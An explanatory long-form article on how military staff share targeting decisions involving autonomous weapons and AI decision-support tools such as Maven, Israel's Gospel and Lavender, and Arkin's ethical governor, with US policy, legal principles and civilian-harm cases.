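# How commanders, analysts and operators share decisions about lethal autonomous weapons

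## What is decided before an autonomous weapon attacks, and by whom?

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example is a drone that flies to an area, searches for enemy vehicles with its own camera and dives on one that its software recognises. This definition follows the wording of the US Department of Defense; governments have never agreed on an international one. It depends on who chooses the target, however simple or sophisticated the machine is. The idea is older than current AI. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters in the early 1990s, and *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a Just Security article from the summer of 2026, counts it as arguably a lethal autonomous weapon.

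Before anyone activates a weapon that can attack without further human action, people have already settled what the attack is for, what counts as a target, where and for how long the weapon may search, which civilians are likely to be nearby and whether the attack would be lawful. In most armed forces, several different people make these decisions, many of which are now informed by software.

Much of that software consists of decision-support systems, which analyse, recommend or predict but leave the decision to a person. One example is a program that flags possible rocket launchers in satellite images. A more contested example is an ethical decision model, which scores, ranks or blocks possible attacks by ethical or legal criteria. A model that only scores attacks is plainly decision support, but one that can block an attack comes closer to making a decision itself, at least until a person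 overrides it.

One attack may involve both a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon. Suppose that an image-recognition program finds what looks like a mobile air-defence launcher in a valley. Another program helps the staff draw up courses of action, the options put to the commander, including waiting and not attacking. The commander chooses to send a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to strike, and permits it to attack any launcher of that type within an area of four square kilometres over the next forty minutes. People make the decisions up to the launch, with advice from software, and the munition then selects the launcher to attack. If the first program mistook a farmer's irrigation rig for a launcher, that error influenced the commander's choice of area, and inspecting the weapon alone would not reveal it.

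### The four roles and the legal adviser

The commander is the officer with authority to approve an attack or to delegate that approval. Which commander has this authority depends on the force's orders, and often on how much civilian harm the staff expect. A company commander may be able to approve one strike, while another needs approval from a division or theatre headquarters. The intelligence analyst establishes what a target is, where it is and which civilians are near it. The operator activates and supervises the weapon, and can sometimes stop it.

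The operations analyst works between the commander and the operator, preparing the options, matching weapons to targets, estimating their effects and running the decision model if there is one. Armed forces do not use that title uniformly. In a US joint headquarters, several people do this work. The operations directorate (J-3) and its fires staff run the process and keep the options in line with the wider plan. Targeting officers, who in some headquarters belong to the intelligence directorate (J-2) instead, assemble the file on each target. Weaponeers work out which munition, fuze and angle of attack would produce the damage the commander wants, and other specialists estimate the damage to everything around the target. In a small unit, one officer may do all of this alongside other duties. The US military also employs operations research analysts, who have a similar title but are statisticians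 and modellers and may never work on a strike.

Intelligence and operations also overlap in practice. In *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, Aftergood (2016) described selecting and validating targets as a job for both military planners and intelligence analysts. He was writing about a Pentagon manual on target development, which a 2022 edition has since replaced. Target development is finished before an operator does anything, and according to the manual, carelessness at this stage could, in extreme cases, do strategic damage to the United States and its allies.

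A legal adviser, who in US forces is a uniformed lawyer called a judge advocate, works alongside these four. The adviser tells the commander whether a proposed attack seems lawful and what changes would make it more clearly lawful, but does not approve the attack. The commander can in principle go ahead against this advice, but would have to justify that decision if the attack went wrong.

### What the law asks of them

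The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war. Three of its principles shape almost every targeting decision.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. The staff therefore have to establish what a potential target is and what evidence supports that identification.

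Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The staff have to ask how much harm they expect, what they would gain, and whether the gain can justify the harm.

Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change. At this stage, the staff ask what more they could reasonably do, and who will call off the attack if civilians arrive, for example on a bus.

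Different people answer these questions. Distinction depends mostly on the intelligence analyst's facts. Proportionality depends on the operations analyst's estimate of harm and the commander's view of how much the launcher in the valley matters to the campaign. Everyone, including the operator, is involved in precautions. The force must also follow its rules of engagement, which are its own orders on when and how its members may use force. These are often narrower than the law, so a particular commander may not be allowed to approve a strike even if it is lawful.

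### From finding a target to assessing the strike

The targeting cycle covers the steps from setting objectives and finding a target to attacking it and assessing the result. It starts well before any particular target appears, with the commander's objectives, priorities and restrictions, including a list of places the force must not strike, such as hospitals. For a single attack, US forces follow six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers and journalists often call these steps the kill chain.

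In the *find* step, sensors and analysts look for anything that might be a target. The intelligence analyst decides whether a detection deserves a closer look. The commander has already influenced that decision by choosing where to point a limited number of sensors.

In the *fix* step, the analyst identifies the object and locates it precisely enough for a weapon to hit it. In the valley, this means telling a launcher from a decoy or an irrigation rig, and finding out whether anyone lives in the farmhouse two hundred metres away. Most of the work of distinguishing military targets from civilians and civilian objects happens during this step.

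*Track.* Because launchers move, analysts and sensor crews keep the object in view and judge whether it is still the one they identified earlier. If they lose it behind a ridge, they may have to fix it again. The operations staff use the commander's priorities to decide whether a surveillance drone should stay on this launcher and leave something else unwatched.

*Target.* People in most of the roles work together in this step, which confusingly shares its name with the thing being attacked. The operations analyst compares weapons, estimates the damage to the launcher and the farmhouse, checks the restrictions, makes sure no friendly aircraft are in the way and proposes courses of action to the commander. The legal adviser comments on them. The commander then decides whether to attack, with what, and within which limits.

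In the *engage* step, the operator activates the weapon, watches it as far as the radio link allows, and stops it if the situation changes and the weapon can still receive the command. With a missile aimed at fixed coordinates, little remains to decide. But the loitering munition does its own finding, fixing and tracking after launch, and then selects a launcher to attack. The commander approved a description of a target, an area and a length of time, but nobody approved that particular launcher as a target.

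*Assess.* Analysts study images and other reports to establish what the weapon hit and whom it harmed. The operations analyst may recommend a second strike, and the commander decides whether to order it. After an autonomous attack, analysts must also work out what the weapon classified its target as. They may be unable to do this without a record of its sensor data.

The time available for these steps depends on whether the targeting is deliberate or dynamic. In deliberate targeting, the staff know of the target in advance and have hours, days or longer to build its file, compare weapons and get legal advice. They then either schedule the attack or hold it ready. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that are unexpected or identified too late for that process. The steps and legal duties are the same, but a small group may have to complete them in minutes, often with one person covering two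 roles.

An autonomous weapon does not fit neatly into either deliberate or dynamic targeting. The staff can plan its mission days ahead, with every review that deliberate targeting allows, but the weapon still comes upon its actual target during the flight, as in dynamic targeting. Any judgement about that encounter has to go into the limits beforehand, unless an operator is watching and has time to act.

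### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses different terms. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only what a person has selected, "on the loop" if the weapon selects targets itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if it selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" with its category of operator-supervised autonomous weapons. So the Pentagon still counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous.

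Whether a weapon has a human in the loop or on the loop can depend on a force's rules as much as on its hardware. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and according to Just Security the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. A change of orders could move the drone from one category to the other.

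There is less evidence about weapons that attack without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, as an autonomous loitering munition, reportedly able to find, select and attack a target without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that no one has fielded a weapon with true end-to-end autonomy on board, though the V2U has come closest. A few pages later, however, it says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which seems to contradict that claim.

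A bigger problem is that the loop terms describe only the moment of firing. CSIS estimates that three to six people take part when one Ukrainian or Russian first-person-view drone hits a target: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to attack. "Human in the loop" fits the pilot or the commander, but leaves out the rest of the crew and whoever reported the target, judged the building next door to be empty and chose the size of the warhead. An operator who confirms a picture on a screen is in the loop, but may have no way of checking those earlier judgements.

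Official assurances tend to have the same gap. ABC 17 News reported in May 2026 that some congressional Democrats were asking whether AI was partly at fault for a US strike that February on an elementary school in Iran. Iranian state media put the number of children killed at 168 or more. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." The lawmakers' question is not evidence that software erred, but Hegseth's answer does not settle it, because a person can make the final decision based on a target file that software helped to write. ABC 17 News also noted that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI.

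### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The department revised it in January 2023. The directive's central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

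Under this rule, people can exercise judgement by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without having to steer it or approve each target. In a 2018 paper the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level of judgement could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision of the directive, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Just Security interprets the directive to mean that US forces currently lack authority to deploy offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It found no report that they had done so, but also no official statement ruling it out.

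The directive does impose duties and reviews. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported for the department that those who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. The duty therefore covers commanders as well as operators. The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits that commanders and operators intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. Senior officials must approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. The directive binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

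Allies use similar wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, lists the US phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how a staff should divide the judgement among the people who share it.

The directive is now under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to issue an update and required a review every year after that. Xinhua's Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relaying a Washington Post report, wrote that the government had still published no new version by late September, which left the January 2023 text as the latest public one. The memorandum gives little indication of what will replace it. In it, the White House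 wants AI systems to respect the chain of command and holds commanders accountable "at every level", but neither repeats nor withdraws the phrase about human judgment.

Congress may define "appropriate levels of human judgment" in law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee had voted in June to make the phrase a legal standard that requires human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an attack, a fail-safe for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The House committee's version left far more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. The Senate text would at least give the people who assess a strike some basis for their assessment.

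Bloomberg reported in June that the Pentagon had separately approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, the guidance that describes the staff's work. The Pentagon has not released the text, and second-hand accounts of Bloomberg's report disagree. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a company blog, says the doctrine moves people from initiating strikes to monitoring strikes that AI initiates. *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, describes such a shift as a future possibility and says that humans initiate the action under current rules. Sputnik's narrower account is safer to rely on until the text is released. It also fits better with what US commanders said that month. Schogol, of the military news site Task & Purpose, reported that they wanted AI to speed up the kill chain but not to control it.

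Critics of the directive's definitions disagree about how much to change them. Just Security would keep the present categories but tighten them. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and the Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm against such a formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the original group, it is unclear whether the operator has still selected the targets or the drones are now selecting them. If the drones are selecting them, the swarm has become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight without anyone deciding that it should.

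CSIS proposes a larger change. It argues that the Pentagon still thinks of an autonomous weapon as the thing that flies, even though the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once can also select and engage targets, as the directive uses those terms. CSIS would define an autonomous weapon as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding it, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That seems right for software that sends weapons against targets by itself. But CSIS also says the directive would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which drops the condition about human intervention. That broader wording would include the image-recognition program in the valley, even though an analyst and a commander both had a chance to reject its output. How realistic that chance is depends on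 how much of the file they can still check themselves and how many such files reach them in a day.

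## How is the work divided in AI-assisted targeting today?

The best-documented case of AI in a targeting staff is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find targets, compare weapons and pass strike requests up the chain of command. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting units. At the time, its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, took over and now supplies the platform. Maven is a decision-support system because a person orders each strike.

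### From a yellow box to a strike order

Suppose the launcher in the valley appears in Maven, which gathers satellite images, drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals and written reports onto one map. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. An intelligence analyst then confirms or rejects the label. The box means only that this part of the image resembles launchers in the training data, and the analyst still has to do the rest of the fix step.

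A confirmed target passes to the operations staff. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects the target and Maven lists the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, comparing them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Operations analysts used to do this matching by hand. Maven can also show where civilians are, but the criteria CSIS lists for comparing weapons do not include the harm each one would do to the farmhouse, so someone on the staff has to add that to the comparison.

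Targeting requests go up for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a digital workflow that runs from intelligence analysts to the decision-makers who choose targets, then to the firing units, and back to analysts who examine the damage. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, gives a similar account, in which algorithms perform particular tasks within the cycle but do not turn raw data into an approved target.

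The division of work is less clear in the demonstrations, where a single user picks the detected target, chooses the weapon, orders the strike and watches the result on one screen. The demonstrations may leave out the approvals, but they suggest that the software does not require the analyst and the commander to be different people. Whether they are depends on the force's orders and on each account's permissions, which Maven can restrict by role.

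Much of the time Maven saves was once spent on dull work. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Analysts who no longer carry printouts between terminals could in principle use the time saved to check targets or to process more of them.

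US forces have certainly processed more targets. CSIS reports that Maven helped them strike over 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports Stanley's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Neither figure comes with the number of analysts who checked the targets or the number of proposed targets they rejected, so readers can't calculate how long anyone spent on each.

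The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Every US combatant command (a headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare) now has the system. The Marine Corps widened its access under a licence that took effect on 1 October, according to *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026). Not all these users choose targets, because the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, supply chains and budgets.

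### Twenty people for two thousand

The most repeated claim about Maven is that some 20 people now do targeting work that once took 2,000. It comes from Probasco's study, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in August 2024. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. They studied how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, developed Maven with commercial companies. They did not evaluate the system's targeting, and the staffing claim takes up only a few lines of the study.

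Probasco wrote that the corps's targeting cell, in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, had matched the "performance" of the cell that handled urgent targets during Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in US military history. Probasco did not define performance, which could mean targets handled per hour or the minutes between detection and firing. A staff could do well on either measure while misidentifying many of the targets it fired at.

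The headcounts may not measure the same thing either. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, whereas the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, a phrase that could include many people outside the room. The 20 presumably exclude the Palantir engineers who worked beside the soldiers and the staff of at least 21 companies that helped build and adjust the software. The two cells were also about two decades apart, and communications and satellite imagery improved in that time regardless of Maven. Finally, the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets that had no one living nearby.

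The study is decent evidence that Maven lets a small staff move targets through the process quickly, but it gives no error rate for that staff. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts with the corps identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time in tests, against about 60 per cent for Maven's algorithms. If those figures are right, the process relied heavily on analysts to catch the algorithms' mistakes. The soldiers seem to have understood that the algorithms needed checking. Probasco found that they noticed when changing weather degraded an algorithm, and that operators switched algorithms off when accuracy fell.

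Army leaders described a further goal of having firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of 20 people handled them all, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That time would have to cover identifying the target, choosing the weapon, estimating civilian harm and giving approval.

Later accounts disagree about the date of the result. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET follow-up published in July, dates it to 2022, two years after a first trial that had not gone especially well. CSIS dates it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. *Beyond Targeting* also says that 20 people did the work of 2,000, which is a stronger claim than the original one of matching a single cell's undefined performance.

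The Pentagon has since added large language models to Maven, letting analysts question the system in ordinary English, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her 2026 book *Project Maven*, that these models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until the company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which company's model would replace it in Maven. Whenever the model changes, analysts have to learn again which mistakes to expect.

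### Options within seconds

On 25 June 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out a series of tasks on a user's behalf). According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners in the project. Palantir supplies part of the technology, and Lumbra, a newer company, supplies software to coordinate the agents.

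The department insists that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". On that description it is decision support, like Maven, but it takes on more of the staff's work. In the Maven workflow, the software marks an object and an analyst decides whether it matters. An agent that scans the feeds and delivers finished options would take over the intelligence analyst's work of watching the feeds, making the first judgement that a development deserves attention, and comparing reports. It would also write at least the first draft of the courses of action, which is the operations analyst's job. This division is an inference from what the product is meant to do, because the announcement does not assign tasks by role. The announcement also does not specify whether an analyst must check the options before the commander sees them, which matters more than the speed. MeriTalk, a government-technology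 news site, described the agents as "human-supervised" and listed "predictive targeting" among their uses, without explaining either phrase.

Not everyone thinks the agents are ready. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cited Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argued in 2025 that a language model performs a limited amount of computation for each word-fragment it produces, and so must fail on tasks that need more. This is a theoretical argument about language models in general, and an agent can get round part of it by handing calculations to ordinary software. Another worry in the article seems harder to dismiss. A defence intelligence security official, not involved in Agent Network, said that many Pentagon offices are now deploying agents and that keeping track of how each one performs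 is a major challenge. If an agent leaves out the report that the farmhouse has tenants, the commander sees a tidy set of options with nothing visibly missing. (Some critics argue that agents of this kind displace human interpretation altogether.)

### Gospel and Lavender

The most detailed allegations that analysts spend little time reviewing a machine's suggestions concern Israel's war in Gaza. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco place two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, in the same broad class as Maven. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to published accounts, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

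Most of what the public knows about Israel's AI targeting systems comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. In November 2023, his sources said that Gospel, one of these systems, produced targets like a factory, and that a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, had said earlier that year that an AI system produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the fighting of May 2021, compared with the 50 a year that intelligence staff had once produced.

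Abraham's report on Lavender followed in April 2024 and drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time, and the army then gave sweeping approval to use its lists. From then on, the officers said, they did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

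At 20 seconds each, one analyst could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of ordinary shifts. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have been wrongly marked. Checking each person's sex would catch only the women among them. An analyst who makes only this check formally confirms the target, as in the Maven workflow, but has hardly any means of finding a mistake.

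The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law. The military had earlier written that Gospel gives a recommendation to a human researcher, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the researcher's own identification.

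The military and the officers contradict each other about what Lavender is. Their accounts of the analysts' work conflict less, because the military described what its orders require and the officers described what they did, and both could be true. All six officers were anonymous and spoke to the same journalist, which is a reason for some caution. The military gave no average checking time or rejection rate, though either figure would have been a better response to the charge than a description of the rules.

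### The school in Minab

Members of Congress were asking whether AI was partly at fault for the US missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed at least 175 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to Lawfare, a US national-security law publication. The school building had once been part of a military base. It had been converted to civilian use long before the strike, but US Central Command found in a preliminary assessment that American intelligence maps did not show the change.

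Accounts differ on the software's part in the attack on the school. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The wording leaves unclear whether this was Central Command's finding or the association's own understanding. The same article quotes officials who told the New York Times in March that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" and blamed human error. Those officials had an obvious interest in protecting a system that the Pentagon was expanding, but they may still be right. None of these accounts shows that an AI system misidentified the school, or that the school would have escaped attack if people had drawn up the list without AI.

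The established failure was in the analyst's work, where somebody should have asked how old the map was. Information about the school was not hard to find. Hudson, in an opinion article for Foreign Policy in Focus, pointed out that the school had a public website, had posted photographs of its pupils and was visible in satellite imagery. AI could have made such a mistake more likely. Software that takes a building's function from an outdated database will repeat the error on every screen that displays the target, and an analyst who checks the label against the same database will not catch it.

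While the investigation was still open, Lawfare argued that the question of AI distracted from a deeply flawed process for selecting targets. That seems largely right about the cause of the error, but it is a less convincing reason to stop asking about AI, because the number of targets a process handles affects how often anyone has time to look up a school's website.

### Early Maven strikes in Syria and Somalia

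Advocates of AI-assisted targeting claim that it spares civilians. If so, the effect might show up where US forces have used it for years. Shabibi (2026) looked for it in Somalia in *Maven's dawn*, a study published on 18 November 2026 by Airwars, a group that records civilian harm. The study's dividing line is December 2017, when, according to Manson's reporting, US forces introduced Maven's computer vision at the Baledogle airbase.

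The method is a simple before-and-after count of the strikes that Airwars attributes to US forces. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the version of the study that The Intercept published, gives the numbers:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
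| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The minimum estimate of civilian deaths more than tripled, partly because there were many more strikes. At the earlier rate of about 0.4 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed around 60 civilians. The other 19 or so deaths reflect a rise of roughly a third in deaths per strike. These numbers are small, so a single strike that killed many civilians could shift them noticeably.

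Maven was also not the only change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened an earlier requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the toll even without new software. The change in who approves strikes makes the comparison particularly difficult, because the analysts' tools and the commander's role changed at nearly the same time.

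Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the deaths. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and he wrote that without that information, establishing Maven's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". He concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the same data could not have shown a modest benefit either. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The Intercept's article included no response from the Pentagon.

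*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven and a human commander divided the work in one strike in Syria. The strike took place during the October 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the village of Barisha. While most American surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A man named Barakat later told NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

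Maven correctly detected a vehicle. It was an intelligence analyst's job to determine who was inside and why the vehicle was on that road, but the published account does not mention anyone doing so before the commander acted. The early models were often wrong even about objects. Manson's book puts their accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent, though these figures are not specific to Somalia or Barisha.

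Better records would resolve some of this uncertainty. In March 2026, Airwars (2026) and The Independent reported on Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who died in an air strike in Iraq in February 2024. The US military had accepted that it killed him unintentionally, and a senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting. When asked, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. If so, the military cannot compare its own error rates with and without Maven.

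### When the launch is the last decision

In every case described so far, a person saw information about the individual target before the attack, even if it was only a name and they saw it for only 20 seconds. Some reports from Ukraine describe attacks in which nobody saw any information about the individual target beforehand.

With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, the pilot picks a vehicle on the video feed and locks the drone onto it, and software steers the last stretch in case Russian jamming cuts the radio link. The Saker Scout, a Ukrainian quadcopter, can also attack without a pilot choosing the target. David Hambling reported in New Scientist in October 2023 that Saker Scouts had found and attacked Russian targets with no human involvement after launch. The developer said that the software recognised 64 types of military object, and that forces had used the autonomous mode only on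 a small scale.

The evidence for the Saker Scout attacks is thin. It comes mainly from a company with a product to promote, and there is no independent count of such attacks or their mistakes. It also seems to conflict with CSIS's view, in its 2026 paper on autonomy, that nobody has yet fielded a weapon with true end-to-end autonomy on board. The attacks may have been trials, or CSIS may be using a stricter standard. Russia's V2U reportedly works in a similar way to the Saker Scout.

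If the reports are accurate, the staff do all their work before the launch, as with the loitering munition in the valley. Intelligence analysts have to establish that an area holds enemy vehicles and few civilians, and that this will stay true throughout the flight. With the link jammed, the operator can't intervene, and nobody can notice that a truck of a listed type is now carrying refugees. An analyst looking at a yellow box in Maven at least has a chance to see that. Bot Mutiny notes that the definition in the UN talks on autonomous weapons covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so a treaty using that definition would cover the Saker Scout in this mode but not Maven.

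The strike also becomes harder to assess. Forces have the most reason to use the autonomous mode where jamming is heavy, and that jamming may also stop the drone from sending back video of what it hit.

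## How does an ethical decision model score a proposed attack?

Maven leaves the staff to work out what each weapon would do to the farmhouse. An ethical decision model would make that comparison in software. Researchers have tried to build one using rules that block an attack, weighted sums that rank the options, or probabilities that express confidence in an attack's legality. With any of these methods, someone still has to specify what is on the ground and how much each kind of harm matters.

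### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known blocking model in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. He called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe speeds. The governor sits between the software that proposes to fire and the hardware that releases the weapon. It can stop an attack, or change the weapon and the point of release. Arkin's team tested a prototype on a simulated drone that flew a set route with permission to attack enemy troops, convoys and tanks inside marked zones.

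The prototype works through a list of constraints, each of which states a logical condition. A prohibition stops the attack if its condition is true. One prohibition, drawn from the law of armed conflict, applies when the drone has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. An obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, gives the drone a reason to attack. The prototype keeps prohibitions that come from the law in permanent storage, where changing one requires special "two-key" permission. It keeps rules of engagement in a temporary store for the current mission. Every constraint includes a plain-language explanation that a companion program, the responsibility advisor, can use.

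Before the checks begin, the drone must have authority to use lethal force, the attack must serve a military need, and someone must have assumed responsibility for it. The governor then goes through four steps in order:

1. *Identification.* The sensor software assigns the target to a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, with a degree of certainty. If the certainty falls short of a threshold that the staff set before the mission, the drone does not fire, though it may manoeuvre for a better look.
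2. *Prohibitions.* Every active prohibition must be false. If one is true, the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule the attack would have broken.
3. *Obligations.* At least one obligation must be true.
4. *Proportionality.* The governor estimates the harm that a weapon would do from each possible release point, rejects any point that would breach a prohibition, and checks whether the least harmful one is acceptable for a target of that importance.

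The check on obligations can stop an attack that breaks no rule. Arkin, in a collection from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), wrote that the obligation comes from a human commander. Without it, the drone carries on with its mission without attacking.

The proportionality step uses a table with five levels of military necessity. A target at level 1 justifies no collateral damage, level 2 allows a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. Arkin's team described these values as purely hypothetical. A real force would have to set its own, and a commander who moved a target from level 2 to level 3 would raise the number of civilians the drone may kill.

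In one simulated case, enemy soldiers gather in a cemetery for a funeral. The drone identifies them correctly and its controller proposes to attack, but the governor blocks the attack because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy is standing between a hospital, an apartment building and a parked taxi. Some release points for a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, which is prohibited. The governor finds a release point that spares both buildings and approves the attack, although anyone in the taxi may die.

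The taxi example shows that the harm to civilians can depend on the order in which the program tries weapons. It starts with the most effective weapon and accepts it as soon as it finds a tolerable release point. It therefore minimises harm for that weapon, without comparing the harm from all the weapons on board. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away, while a Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance and a radius of 20 feet. The drone was carrying Hellfires, and using one might have spared the taxi, but the search stopped before reaching them. The search order therefore determined the outcome, although whether a better chance of destroying the convoy is worth the lives in the taxi is a moral question.

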